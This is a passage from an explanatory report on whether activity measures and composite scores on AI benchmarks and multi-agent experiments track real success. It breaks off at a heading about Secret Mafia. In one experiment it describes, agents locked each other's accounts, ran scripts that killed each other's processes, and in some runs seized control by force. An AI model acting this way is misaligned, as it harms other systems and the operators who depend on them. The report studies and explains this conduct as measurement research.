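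A correlation of 0.9 with general capability is realistic for ordinary benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* analysed 12 benchmarks and found that a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variance in scores across 96 model configurations, which corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.89 with that component. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) tested 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance and every benchmark correlated with it at more than 0.76. These benchmarks measure success on tasks, though, so the 0.9 for activity is an assumption. Message counts might follow capability less closely, or fall as capability rises if better agents need fewer messages.

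General capability also explains much of the agreement between benchmarks that supposedly measure something narrower. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (Navasardyan and Davtyan, 2026) compared 51 models on 12 tests of spatial and robotic reasoning. The average rank correlation between pairs of tests was 0.487. When the paper removed the influence of each model's general capability, which it estimated from nine unrelated benchmarks, the average fell to 0.250.

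A score can correlate with capability and still have an obvious flaw. R-Judge tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour in records of what agents did. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that one of its scores, F1, had a rank correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge, across 20 models. But F1 gives no credit for recognising harmless records as harmless, so a rule that calls every record unsafe scores 0.69, and five real models scored lower. The paper also found that accuracy on the harmless records alone correlated 0.85 with MMLU in the first nine models but 0.16 in all 20, so such correlations can depend heavily on which models the sample includes.

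Models that perform similarly are hard to rank in practice too. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) found that small benchmarks agree with full-size ones more often when the models differ more in performance. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) analysed five benchmarks question by question, and each was least informative about the models at the top of its range. On one benchmark whose models were close in ability, accuracy correlated at just 0.21 with an overall estimate of capability.

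### Separating capability from model size

If a common cause makes scores agree, an investigator can try to measure it and remove its effect. Kearns (2025) tried this with model size (the number of trained parameters) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. Larger models generally do better on most tests, so a statistical analysis may mistake size for an ability.

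Kearns used data from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models until March 2025. He took the accuracy of 4,395 models on 19 sets of multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, whose tasks include detecting sarcasm, checking formal arguments and keeping track of shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64. After he subtracted the accuracy that model size alone would predict, it fell to 0.48. Model size therefore explains some of the agreement between sets, but much of it remains.

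Kearns then compared ways of inferring abilities from the scores. A latent factor model treats each score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved abilities plus an error specific to the test:

score = Σ (weight × ability) + error

Observational scaling laws, an approach from computer science, also reduce the scores to a few dimensions but have no separate error term. Kearns's "structured capabilities" model keeps the error term and lets model size influence the abilities, which influence the scores. It also fits the scores to an S-shaped curve, because accuracy levels off near random guessing and near 100%.

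The plain factor model found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the tests' shared variance. Size explained 47% of the variation in that factor (*R*² = 0.474). The structured model instead found three factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concluded that the general factor was an illusion produced by size, but his own comparisons support a weaker conclusion. When he applied the S-shaped transformation without including size, he got almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation probably accounts for most of the change from one factor to three. All three factors in the structured model also still rise with size.

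He tested prediction by withholding one set of questions at a time, fitting each method to the models in the bottom 80% on that set, and predicting the scores of the top 20%. The structured model had an average squared error of 1.156, compared with 1.473 for observational scaling laws, and did better on 12 of the 19 sets. The difference was far from statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). A prediction from size alone had an error of 1.699 on the models used for fitting and 3.561 on the top 20%. Some of that increase comes from the usual difficulty of predicting beyond the data, but it also fits the restricted-range calculation, which shows that a variable that helps to sort a whole field may not help much to sort its leaders.

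The study covers only one collection of rather artificial multiple-choice questions and does not include agents. The names of the abilities are Kearns's interpretation of patterns in the data, and the data cannot establish that size causes them. He also did not compare the abilities with any outcome outside the benchmark.

Developers of leading models rarely publish model sizes, so *One Capability or Many?* used release dates as a substitute. The dates explained about half the variation in its main factor (*R*² = 0.505). Adjusting for them lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty interval for this drop includes zero. A leaderboard that mixes old and new models therefore ranks them largely by a factor correlated with release date. The study advises buyers to compare models released at about the same time.

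### Stability under other weights

Designers often defend a composite score by showing that other weights give nearly the same ranking. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually thorough version of this check. The benchmark gives single agents 97 industrial data-analysis tasks and is meant to measure "self-restraint", which is whether an agent stops or changes course when its own results show that the next analysis would be invalid.

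In one task, inspectors at a circuit-board factory accept or reject boards by eye. The agent has to check whether their decisions match an answer key. The decisions do not match, even after the factory rewrites its criteria. The project should end there, because the recorded reject rates mean little if the inspections are unreliable. All 13 agents calculated the value that showed the inspections had failed the check, then analysed the reject rates anyway. GPT-6-astra ran four extra analyses and Qwen3.8-flash ran 32.

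The score for a task is

score = *H* × (1 − misuse) × integrity

where *H* is the harmonic mean of four quantities: the share of required analyses that the agent ran, the share of its analyses that were required, the accuracy of its numbers, and the share of its decisions that were right. The misuse term penalises violated statistical assumptions, and integrity is 0 if the agent used withheld data and 1 otherwise. On the circuit-board task, GPT-6-astra got 1, 1/3, 1 and 1/2 for the four quantities, so *H* = 4 / (1 + 3 + 1 + 2) ≈ 0.571. It received more than half the points for a project that it should have stopped.

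Peng and colleagues recalculated the ranking under 11 alternative formulas. Ten of the resulting rankings had a rank correlation of at least 0.98 with the original, and the eleventh, based only on the agents' decisions, had a correlation of 0.90. GPT-6-astra came first every time, and no agent moved more than three places. This is evidence against the suspicion that the designers chose a formula to favour a particular winner.

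The check is less demanding than it seems from the number of formulas. Six of the formulas changed only the misuse or integrity term, and these terms had little effect to begin with because misuse averaged 0.023 and no agent used withheld data. Even large changes to the weights often leave a ranking nearly intact. Suppose a score adds up four activity measures that are uncorrelated and vary equally. Doubling the weight of one gives a new total that correlates 0.94 with the old one, or 0.99 if each pair of measures correlates at 0.6. These correlations don't depend on mission success, so they would be just as high if the score were unrelated to it.

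All 11 formulas also reuse the same records and the same judgments about what was correct, so they cannot show whether the score measures self-restraint. Results that Peng and colleagues report separately suggest that it does so only weakly. At comparable points in the tasks, agents chose correctly 92% of the time when they should have continued, but only 19% of the time when they should have stopped or changed course. Every agent scored between 10% and 25% on the latter decisions, and the highest scorer, GPT-5.6-luna, ranks eighth overall.

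A calculation from the published results gives a rank correlation of 0.63 between the overall score and accuracy on these stop-or-divert decisions. Without the two lowest-ranked agents, it falls to 0.39. A drop is expected when the range is narrower, and 11 agents are too few for a precise estimate. The overall score correlates more strongly, at 0.81, with the share of analyses that were required. Agents therefore rank high largely by doing less unnecessary work, which overlaps with self-restraint but is not the same thing.

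Changing the test had more effect than changing the formula. When the instructions stated that a justified early stop counted as completing the task, Claude Fable 5.1 rose from ninth place to third and DeepSeek-v4-pro fell from sixth to eleventh. Human experts also disagreed with the automatic scorer, which no choice of weights could have revealed. In a sample of the stop-or-divert decisions, the scorer counted 17% as correct and the experts counted 50%, mainly because the experts excused agents that ran a forbidden analysis but did not rely on it in their reports.

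Navasardyan and Davtyan found two pairs of near-duplicate tests among their 12 benchmarks. When they merged each pair, 22 of the 51 models moved three or more places. GPT-4o rose nine places, so its original position depended heavily on how often the suite happened to test the same skill.

### Rankings that match expectations

A test has face validity if it appears to measure what it should. For a leaderboard, this often means that the famous models are at the top. Designers who found a leading model in last place would probably search their code for a bug, but they have no such reason to check when the models are in the expected order. That order is weak evidence that the leaderboard measures the right quantity because, as the common-cause calculation shows, almost any score that rises with capability will produce it when the models vary widely in capability.

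*YourBench* (2025) tested its tool for generating test questions from documents by recreating part of MMLU and comparing eight models on the old and new questions. The average scores put the models in exactly the same order, which the paper considered strong support for the tool's validity. Eight models can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so the match is very unlikely to be due to chance. But general capability could produce it even if the new questions tested different knowledge. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, a more specific test of whether the new questions matched the old ones, the correlation was only 0.38.

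One safeguard is to check how well a crude ranking would have done. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, compared its ranking of 12 models with their performance on real company changes. The rank correlation was 0.92, or 0.73 excluding two changes at US banks. Ranking the models by price alone put 67% of pairs in the same order as their performance on the real changes, and a popular leaderboard based on users' preferences did so for 60%. Guessing would average 50%.

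## Experiments that measured both activity and success

Several evaluations published in 2026 recorded both what agents did and whether they succeeded. Teams that could communicate did much better than teams that could not, but the amount of communication or other activity poorly predicted which team succeeded. A small change in how researchers counted could reverse the relationship between activity and success.

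### Messages and completed tasks

In *AgentWorld*, agents with different skills have to combine their work, and they can share what they know only through the game's chat. In one task, a lumberjack supplies logs, a woodworker turns them into sticks, and a wizard makes a staff from five sticks and a bead. Each of the 100 main tasks has a program that checks the game at the end, for example whether anyone holds the staff. A team completes a task only if it meets every criterion.

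| Model | Tasks completed | Partial credit | Messages per task | Collaboration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.0% | 71.5% | 11.0 | 0.320 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.0% | 62.7% | 26.6 | 0.294 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 38.0% | 45.3% | 13.6 | 0.128 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.0% | 62.6% | 44.1 | 0.206 |
| Gemma 4 26B (provisional) | 34.7% | 43.7% | 47.5 | 0.110 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20.0% | 43.5% | 7.5 | 0.125 |

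GPT-5 Mini sent four times as many messages as Gemini 3 Flash but completed fewer tasks. DeepSeek R1-70B sent the fewest messages and completed the fewest tasks. The rank correlation between messages and completed tasks, calculated from the table, is −0.09, though six models are too few for a precise estimate. A leaderboard of message counts would have put Gemma first and Gemini 3 Flash fifth.

This is partly because many messages were useless. The researchers classified 61 communication errors in Gemini's runs. Of these, 23 were outdated or redundant messages, such as a question about sticks after the wizard had already made the staff. In seven others, an agent declared the task finished too early.

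The researchers also ran Gemini 3 Flash under other conditions, along with a baseline that picks legal actions at random without any language model.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 5.7% | 8.3 |
| No communication, but a shared plan written by people | 17.6% | 0 |
| No communication | 22.9% | 0 |
| One agent with all the roles and items | 28.6% | 0 |
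| Standard team | 52.0% | 11.0 |
| Team with one agent who sees every message | 60.0% | 7.9 |

Most of these percentages correspond to whole numbers of successes out of 35 tasks, not 100 (two for random actions, eight for no communication), so they probably come from a 35-task subset that the researchers used for other tests. On that subset, the standard team completed 54.3% of tasks and sent 4.7 messages per task. If the random agents were tested on the same subset, they sent nearly twice as many messages as the standard team, which completed more than nine times as many tasks.

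The table also shows that teams need to exchange certain information, but that sending more messages after that does not make success more likely. Cutting off communication more than halved the success rate, which is why rewarding messages is tempting. But the team with the best-informed coordinator did better than the standard team while sending fewer messages.

### How the method of counting changes the result

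*Silo-Bench* varies team size and difficulty more systematically. It splits the data for a computing problem, such as finding the largest number in a list, among 2 to 100 agents. They have to share enough for every agent to submit the correct answer. The researchers ran 30 problems with six team sizes, three ways of communicating and three open-weight models, for a total of 1,620 runs. The success rate is the average share of agents who submitted the correct answer. Communication density is the number of messages divided by the number of one-way channels between agents:

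density = messages / (*N* × (*N* − 1))

where *N* is the number of agents. The next table gives the results for DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models. The last column multiplies the density by the number of channels to recover the approximate number of messages.

| Agents | Success rate | Density | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.2% | 2.80 | 6 |
| 5 | 48.5% | 1.94 | 39 |
| 10 | 39.9% | 1.19 | 107 |
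| 20 | 33.6% | 0.72 | 274 |
| 50 | 19.0% | 0.25 | 613 |
| 100 | 18.1% | 0.14 | 1,386 |

In this table, success has a rank correlation of 1 with density and −1 with total messages. Neither correlation shows whether agents should talk more or less, because team size affects the number of messages, the density and the chance of success, and larger teams also have more data to combine.

Difficulty similarly complicates the comparison. DeepSeek seems to have communicated more as problems became harder. Its density rose from 0.71 on the easiest group of problems to 1.93 on the hardest, while its success rate fell from 62.0% to 11.7%. Qwen3-Next-80B, the weakest model, seems to have given up on harder problems, as its density fell from 0.62 to 0.16 and its success rate from 20.7% to 1.0%.

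Successful runs had slightly more messages per agent than failed runs (31.2 vs. 27.4) and finished in fewer rounds (8.3 vs. 12.7). Agents verified their work in 98.7% of successful runs and 95.9% of failed ones, so a score that rewarded verification would hardly separate the two. In one failed run, an agent received all the data it needed from its teammates but submitted 619 instead of 620 because of an arithmetic error.

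*Silo-Bench* also measures coordination through its effect on the result, without counting messages. It gives one agent all the data and compares that agent's success rate with the team's:

coordination cost = 1 − (team's success rate / single agent's success rate)

On the hardest problems, GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 60% of the time when one agent had the data and 9% of the time when ten agents shared it. The coordination cost, which is the relative drop in success rate, was therefore 85%. This measure can mislead if the single agent rarely succeeds, because it divides by that agent's success rate, which is then small and imprecise.

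### Changing how agents communicate

Comparisons between models mix differences in communication with differences in capability. *MASBench* (Chu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by keeping the model fixed and changing the rules of communication. In its reasoning task, two agents each hold part of the evidence needed to answer a question. They either talk freely or use set message types for requests, evidence and final answers. For all five models tested, the set message types raised the score and cut message length by 45% to 73%.

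Longer conversations can also accompany success, as in their scheduling task, where five agents have to find a meeting time without revealing their full calendars. When GPT-5-nano agents kept a structured record of the negotiation, their messages grew from 1,116 to 1,763 tokens (pieces of words) per task, but their success rate only rose from 1% to 2%. When they also followed a fixed procedure of searching, proposing and voting, the messages grew to 2,942 tokens and the success rate rose to 42%. For Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, adding the same procedure nearly halved message length and raised the success rate from 36.5% to 62.5%.

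Dividing success by activity can still rank a less successful system above a more successful one. Chu and colleagues report both the score and the score per 1,000 message tokens. On the easier scheduling tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2 with a structured record succeeded 45% of the time and scored 88.8 points per 1,000 tokens. When it also had the fixed procedure, it succeeded 74% of the time but scored slightly less per 1,000 tokens, at 88.1 points.

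Rating the quality of messages does not necessarily show which teams succeed either. In the building game of Nath and colleagues, seven frontier models (the most advanced from leading developers) received higher average ratings than eight open-weight models for spatial reasoning (0.829 versus 0.658) and for taking account of what others knew (0.642 versus 0.502). But their teams made less progress on the structure (0.387 versus 0.525). The builder chose from moves that a program had already verified as useful, so errors by the builder in working out where blocks belonged are unlikely to explain the result.

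### Counting only the actions that helped

A more sophisticated activity measure would leave out useless actions. *AgentWorld* attempts this with its collaboration score, called Causal Collaboration Effectiveness. The calculation works backwards from the result:

1. A language model identifies the action that directly achieved the goal, such as crafting the staff. Some tasks have several such actions.
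2. The language model then goes back through the game one round at a time. In each round, it marks any action that enabled an action it has already marked, for example by supplying materials or useful information.
3. The number of marked actions, divided by all actions by all agents, gives the score. Messages count as actions.
4. A failed task scores zero.

In the staff example, the language model marked 12 of 27 actions, for a score of 0.44. Its instructions were to be generous and mark any action that was even somewhat helpful, so the score probably overstates how much of the work was useful.

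The fourth rule ties the score closely to success. Because failures contribute zero, a model's average is

average score = success rate × average score on completed tasks

For Claude Haiku 4.5, this gives 0.45 × 0.653 = 0.294. Gemini 3 Flash has the best overall average, 0.320, because it completed more tasks. On completed tasks alone, Claude leads with 0.653 to Gemini's 0.609.

*AgentWorld* interprets Gemini's 0.320 as evidence that less than a third of its agents' actions contributed to success. This is misleading as a measure of wasted effort because failed tasks score zero regardless of what the agents did. On the tasks that Gemini completed, about 61% of actions contributed.

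The formula also explains why the ranking is stable. When the researchers repeated the calculation with two other language models as judges, the order of the four main models stayed the same. A judge can change only the score on completed tasks, not the success rate. Dividing the published averages by the success rates isolates that score.

| Model | GPT-4.1 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Llama-4 Maverick as judge |
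|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

Gemini's first figure differs slightly from the published 0.609. Each judge ranks the models in a different order. Claude Sonnet 4 ranks DeepSeek last, while Llama-4 Maverick ranks it first. Claude Haiku's lead over Gemini therefore depends on the choice of judge, and the stable overall ranking comes mostly from the success rates.

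The judges agree fairly well about individual actions. A human annotator agreed with GPT-4.1 on 69 of 84 actions, and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with GPT-4.1 on 84% of 7,298 actions. But even modest disagreement about actions can reorder models whose scores are close. Each model is also scored on a different set of completed tasks, which further weakens the comparison. DeepSeek completed only 20 tasks, which were probably among the easier ones.

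Scoring failures as zero has the advantage that a busy team that fails cannot outrank one that succeeds. But a reader who wants to know how well agents shared the work needs to see the success rate and the score on completed tasks separately.

### Equal partial credit, unequal success

Partial credit in *AgentWorld* is the share of a task's checkpoints that a team reached, and a completed task always earns 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini earned 62.7% and 62.6% partial credit, although Claude completed 45 tasks and GPT-5 Mini 36.

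Claude and GPT-5 Mini tied because GPT-5 Mini got further in the tasks it failed, which made up for failing more often. To produce their totals, GPT-5 Mini's 64 failures must have earned an average of about 42%, and Claude's 55 failures about 32%. Muse-Glimmer-30B completed two more tasks than GPT-5 Mini, but its failures earned an average of only about 12%, so its partial-credit score was 17 points lower.

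An operator who can finish a half-done job may reasonably prefer GPT-5 Mini to Muse, but one who needs a working result has no reason to. The nine-point gap in success rate between Claude and GPT-5 Mini could be due to chance. With 100 tasks per model, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 14 percentage points if the runs are treated as independent.

The meaning of partial credit can also change within one benchmark. On the easiest problems in *Silo-Bench*, it is the share of agents whose answers fall within a tolerance of the correct one. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88.0% by this measure but had a success rate of 62.0%, so about a quarter of the answers were close but wrong. *Silo-Bench* attributes the gap to poor reasoning, but some of it could come from agents that never received a small piece of the data, since a count or an average that omits one piece may still be close.

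### Better proxies, bad games

Software development has several proxies for success, some closer to a finished product than others. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested several of these proxies together in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In the paper's main coding experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each swarm used one of five Claude models, and each agent had its own virtual computer and access to a shared forum and code repository.

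The simplest proxy is the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the shared code. A swarm of 80 Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876, about 11 per agent, and a swarm of 80 Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, about 12 per agent. The agents merged few of these into the main version of the game. The proposals often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

The share of pull requests that agents merge is a better proxy for success, because unmerged code cannot improve the game. The newer Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because their agents avoided each other, with most working in files that no other agent touched.

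Anthropic therefore also measured code sharing. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers calculated the share of code that other agents had written. They then averaged these shares, giving more weight to files where the agent had written more of the code. An agent that works alone scores 0, and one that mostly makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. Only Sonnet 5 combined relatively high code sharing with a high share of merged pull requests.

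Sonnet 5 coordinated best by these measures, but every swarm produced a bad game. The games ran at speeds unsuited to people, had incomprehensible interfaces and were very hard to learn. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Each new proxy corrected a flaw in the previous one, but none measured whether anyone could enjoy the game.

The experiment cannot show how strongly merging or sharing code predicts quality, because the researchers did not score the games and all of them were poor. A project in which some swarms succeeded might have revealed a useful relationship. But using the coordination measures to rank these swarms as game developers would have placed some above others even though the researchers saw little difference between their games.

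Anthropic's search for security flaws came closer to measuring the outcome. A swarm of 45 agents examined 15 open-source projects, reviewed each other's findings and submitted them to a separate agent, which decided whether each flaw was real and new. With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while independent agents found 21 using 6.5 million, so the swarm found about three times as many per token. But the researchers had told the independent agents to search only the core parts of each project, and about half of the swarm's findings came from elsewhere. When the researchers counted only flaws in the core parts, they judged the two methods comparable. Even a count of valid findings can therefore favour one team if the teams have different opportunities to find them.

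### Work that defeats itself

Activity can also prevent success when agents compete for a limited resource. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity. Without another way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that tried to submit jobs 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent had a reason to send more requests because the others were doing the same, but together they flooded the system. If agents were scored by the number of requests they made, this congestion would count as productivity.

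In another experiment, agents undid each other's work. Researchers asked three agents running the same model to convert the same Python program, but gave each a different target language and did not mention the other agents. The agents soon assumed that their rivals were deliberately obstructing them. They locked each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down each other's processes. Some runs ended when one agent took control by force, and others when the agents agreed to a truce.

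This experiment shows that success can also be hard to measure. An agent that locks out its rivals may complete its own assignment. In many of the truces, the agents stopped, removed their malicious code and asked a person to decide. Scoring each agent by its own assignment would favour force, although most operators would presumably prefer the truce. Of 120 runs with Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A designer has to decide whose mission counts before using the final state to judge which team did best.

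### Scores that reward doing too little

Some measures have the opposite fault and favour agents that hardly act. *DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents in 3,825 conversations, with a language model playing the other speaker. In five of the six settings, including banking and healthcare, the agent helps a caller and can look up and change records. To succeed, the agent must leave the records in the right state and, in some scenarios, also take certain actions or say certain things.

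Amazon's Nova 2 Sonic succeeded in 1.1% of conversations on average across the six settings, while the best system, Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0, succeeded in 49.0%. But Nova had the highest selectivity (the share of irrelevant sounds and remarks that an agent correctly ignores) in every setting, with scores from 0.960 to 0.995. It used no tools in more than half of the calls about records, and an agent that seldom responds will also ignore most distractions.

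Nova also did fairly well at turn-taking, or replying at the right moment. Weighting selectivity and turn-taking equally would give it an average of at least 0.76, compared with about 0.57 for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live and 0.53 for GPT-Realtime-2.1, which succeeded in 39.8% and 43.3% of conversations, respectively. Part of the gap in scores arises because an agent has to pause to use a tool, and the pause lowers its turn-taking score.

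Bhosale and colleagues correlated each measure with success across the 25 combinations of system and record-keeping setting, then repeated the calculation without Nova.

| Measure | Rank correlation with success | Without Nova 2 Sonic |
|---|---|---|
| Selectivity | −0.45 | 0.05 |
| Turn-taking | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Conversation progress, rated by a language model | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| Records in the right final state | 0.77 | 0.61 |
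| Share of conversations with too few actions | −0.85 | −0.73 |

A single inactive system changed the correlation for selectivity from roughly zero to clearly negative. The 25 combinations are not independent because each system appears five times, so the figures are less certain than they would be for 25 different systems. The final state is one of the conditions for success, so its correlation with success is partly due to how success is defined.

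The last row is an activity measure that predicts success well. Unlike a raw count, it compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number an ideal agent would need for the same task. In the travel setting, the right response is usually to correct a misunderstanding or refuse a request without changing anything, and the four more active systems exceeded the ideal number of actions in 71% to 78% of conversations. Activity is informative here only because the designers first worked out how many actions each task requires.

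Checking the final state only partly solves the problem, because an agent can pass by doing nothing when the right outcome leaves the records unchanged. Nova's conversations ended with the right records 34.1% to 41.5% of the time in four settings, but only 5.2% of the time in logistics, where more tasks require a change. Its overall success rate stayed near zero because success also required meeting other conditions.

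### Measures that designers corrected

Designers sometimes catch these faults in their own measures. In the sixth setting of *DUPLEXWORLD*, a simulated city, the voice agent has a map and must guide a pedestrian to an entrance. The designers rejected a rule that counted an arrival as soon as the pedestrian reached the destination. In a trial conversation, this rule had given a full score of 1.0 to an agent that led the pedestrian eight blocks too far. The final rule requires the pedestrian to be at the destination when the call ends.

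Success also requires a reasonably direct route, meaning that the shortest route must be at least 75% as long as the one walked. With realistic background noise, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Live got 97.8% of pedestrians to the destination and Grok got 86.7%. Adding the route requirement puts Grok ahead, 53.3% to 48.9%, but that gap is too small to establish a winner with 45 conversations per model. A requirement about the process can be part of the mission, as it is for a pedestrian in a hurry, but its threshold then becomes part of the definition of success.

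Zhu and Chang (2026), in *When Guardrails Look Effective*, went further and declared their own first result invalid. They had simulated hotel bookings between buyer and seller agents to test two rules for an online marketplace. One stopped sellers from asking about private matters such as the buyer's budget, and the other stopped them from forcing optional extras into the basic package. The outcome was economic welfare, the total gain to both sides. In simplified form:

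buyer's gain = value to buyer − price − value of the buyer's alternative

seller's profit = price − cost

welfare = value to buyer − cost − value of the buyer's alternative

The price cancels out when the first two lines are added, so a discount only moves money from seller to buyer. Welfare changes if different bookings take place or if the bookings include different extras.

In the first version, the rules appeared to raise welfare by 87.4, 35.0 and 28.8 units for small, medium and large versions of the Qwen2.5 model. But sellers under the rules offered a basic package with optional extras and the buyer chose the best combination, while sellers without the rules had to make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. When Zhu and Chang gave both groups the same offer format and method of choosing, the effects became 7.2, −13.9 and 23.8. Only the negative effect was clearly different from zero,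 and each figure came from one conversation per buyer profile in each condition. They concluded that the original estimate was invalid and the corrected one inconclusive.

They also checked whether their sellers pursued profit. Stronger instructions to maximise profit made sellers ask more questions to find out how much they could charge, an average of 0.83 per conversation instead of 0.17. But average profit fell from 57.5 to 33.8. The test covered only three buyer profiles with two conversations each, so it cannot show that such instructions generally reduce profit. Still, anyone who judged the sellers by their questions would have wrongly concluded that they were more effective in these conversations.

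Finally, Zhu and Chang replaced the sellers with simple programs with known behaviour. One always chose the most profitable offer, and the other forced buyers to take extras that cost more than they were worth. The two marketplace rules raised the buyers' gain by 44.0 units in both cases. With the profit-maximising seller, profit fell by 68.5, so welfare fell by 24.5. With the wasteful seller, profit fell by only 25.3, so welfare rose by 18.7. A leaderboard that ranked marketplace rules by the buyers' gain would score the two cases equally, even though the rules reduced welfare in the first and increased it in the second.

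## How opponents and teammates change an agent's rating

An agent's results depend on the other players, much as the effect of Zhu and Chang's marketplace rules depended on the sellers. In a game or negotiation, the other agents are part of the task, and they may be strong, weak or unable to make a legal move. A rating therefore describes how an agent performs within a particular population, and replacing the other agents can change it.

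### How Elo and TrueSkill turn results into ratings

The best-known rating system is Elo, which Arpad Elo developed for chess in 1959. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, write the prediction as

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

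Equal ratings give 50%. Solving for the difference shows what lead a given win rate *p* implies:

lead = 400 × log₁₀(*p* / (1 − *p*))

A player who wins 70% of the time against an opponent should lead by about 147 points. The system reaches such numbers by correcting itself after every game:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − predicted chance)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales the correction. If *K* is 24, a player with a 147-point lead gains 7.2 points for a win and loses 16.8 for a loss. At a win rate of 70%, the gains and losses cancel out and the lead does not change.

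*TrueSkill* (Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, 2006) extended this approach to teams and to games with more than two sides. The system stores an estimate of each player's skill, which starts at 25, and the uncertainty in that estimate, which starts at 25/3. An unexpected result changes the estimate more than an expected one, especially when the uncertainty is high. Microsoft's Xbox Live service displayed the estimate minus three times the uncertainty, so newcomers started at 0 and could not reach the top through a few lucky wins.

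Both systems use only the final standings, so they cannot distinguish a player who won by better planning from one who won because an opponent typed an invalid move. Their ratings are also relative. As *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) points out, adding the same amount to every Elo rating leaves all the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 1,600 can only be interpreted relative to the other ratings in its pool.

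Changing the pool can change the rating difference between two agents even if both play exactly as before. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If every pair plays equally often, the best-fitting Elo ratings imply that A beats C in about 78% of games, which is already too low. When the pool contains ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63%, because most of the evidence about A and C now comes from their close games against B. Elo also fails when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. If rock, paper and scissors were players, all three would have the same rating, and Elo would predict a 50% chance in every match, even though rock always beats scissors.

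### When an error decides the game

Suppose an agent wins 70% of the games that run to their proper end. Now suppose that half of all games end early because some other player makes an illegal move, and that the agent wins half of these, since the player at fault is as often a teammate as an opponent. Its win rate becomes

0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 50% = 60%

and its lead over the average opponent shrinks from 147 points to about 70. The agent plays as well as before, but it has lost more than half of its lead.

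In a two-player game, an agent with no strategic advantage can still gain a rating lead of about 70 points because its opponents forfeit. If it never makes an illegal move, its opponents forfeit 20% of games, and it wins half of the rest, its win rate is 20% + 0.8 × 50% = 60%. A better strategist that forfeits often may rank below this agent. Against the same opponents, an agent that forfeits 30% of games and wins 70% of the half that are finished has a win rate of 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 55%, which gives it a lead of about 35 points.

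A buyer might reasonably prefer the careful agent, because an illegal move is a real failure. But part of the careful agent's lead depends on opponents who break the rules. Against opponents who never forfeit, the careful agent would win 50% of its games and the careless one 49%.

### The MindGames competition

Wang, Thöni and colleagues (2026), in *MINDGAMES*, found this problem in the results of a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. The organisers wanted to measure social and strategic reasoning, including the ability to work out what other players believe and intend. A total of 76 teams submitted 944 agents, which played 29,571 games of four kinds:

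- In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among three battlefields.
- In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, three players talk, then each chooses whether to cooperate with or betray each of the others.
- In Codenames, two pairs compete. One member of each pair gives one-word clues to help the other find the pair's secret words on a board.
- In Secret Mafia, two of six players are secretly mafia members who eliminate the others at night. By day, everyone discusses and votes to eliminate a suspect.

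An open ladder ran from July to October 2025. The organisers then froze the qualifying agents, reset their TrueSkill ratings and ran a final stage of 4,264 games. The "Efficient" division was limited to open-weight models with fewer than 9 billion parameters, and the "Unlimited" division was open to any model.

Agents often broke the rules, and each game dealt with this differently.

| Game | Consequence of an invalid action | Final-stage games with an error |
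|---|---|---|
| Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma | The software replaces it with a choice to cooperate | 0% |
| Colonel Blotto | One retry, then the player loses | 8.5% |
| Codenames | An illegal clue ends the game at once, as a forfeit | 38.6% |
| Secret Mafia | One retry for a vote, then the player is out; the software corrects actions by the doctor and detective | 50.3% |

Wang and colleagues call an error fatal if it ends the game or removes the player, and non-fatal if the software repairs it and play continues. The percentages therefore reflect the software's leniency as well as the agents' competence. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, no agent could forfeit, whatever it wrote. Repairs can also affect the result. A player who cooperates when its opponent betrays it gets 0 points while the opponent gets 5, so an agent whose garbled move is changed to "cooperate" may lose a game that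 is logged as clean.

### Outlasting other players' errors in Secret Mafia

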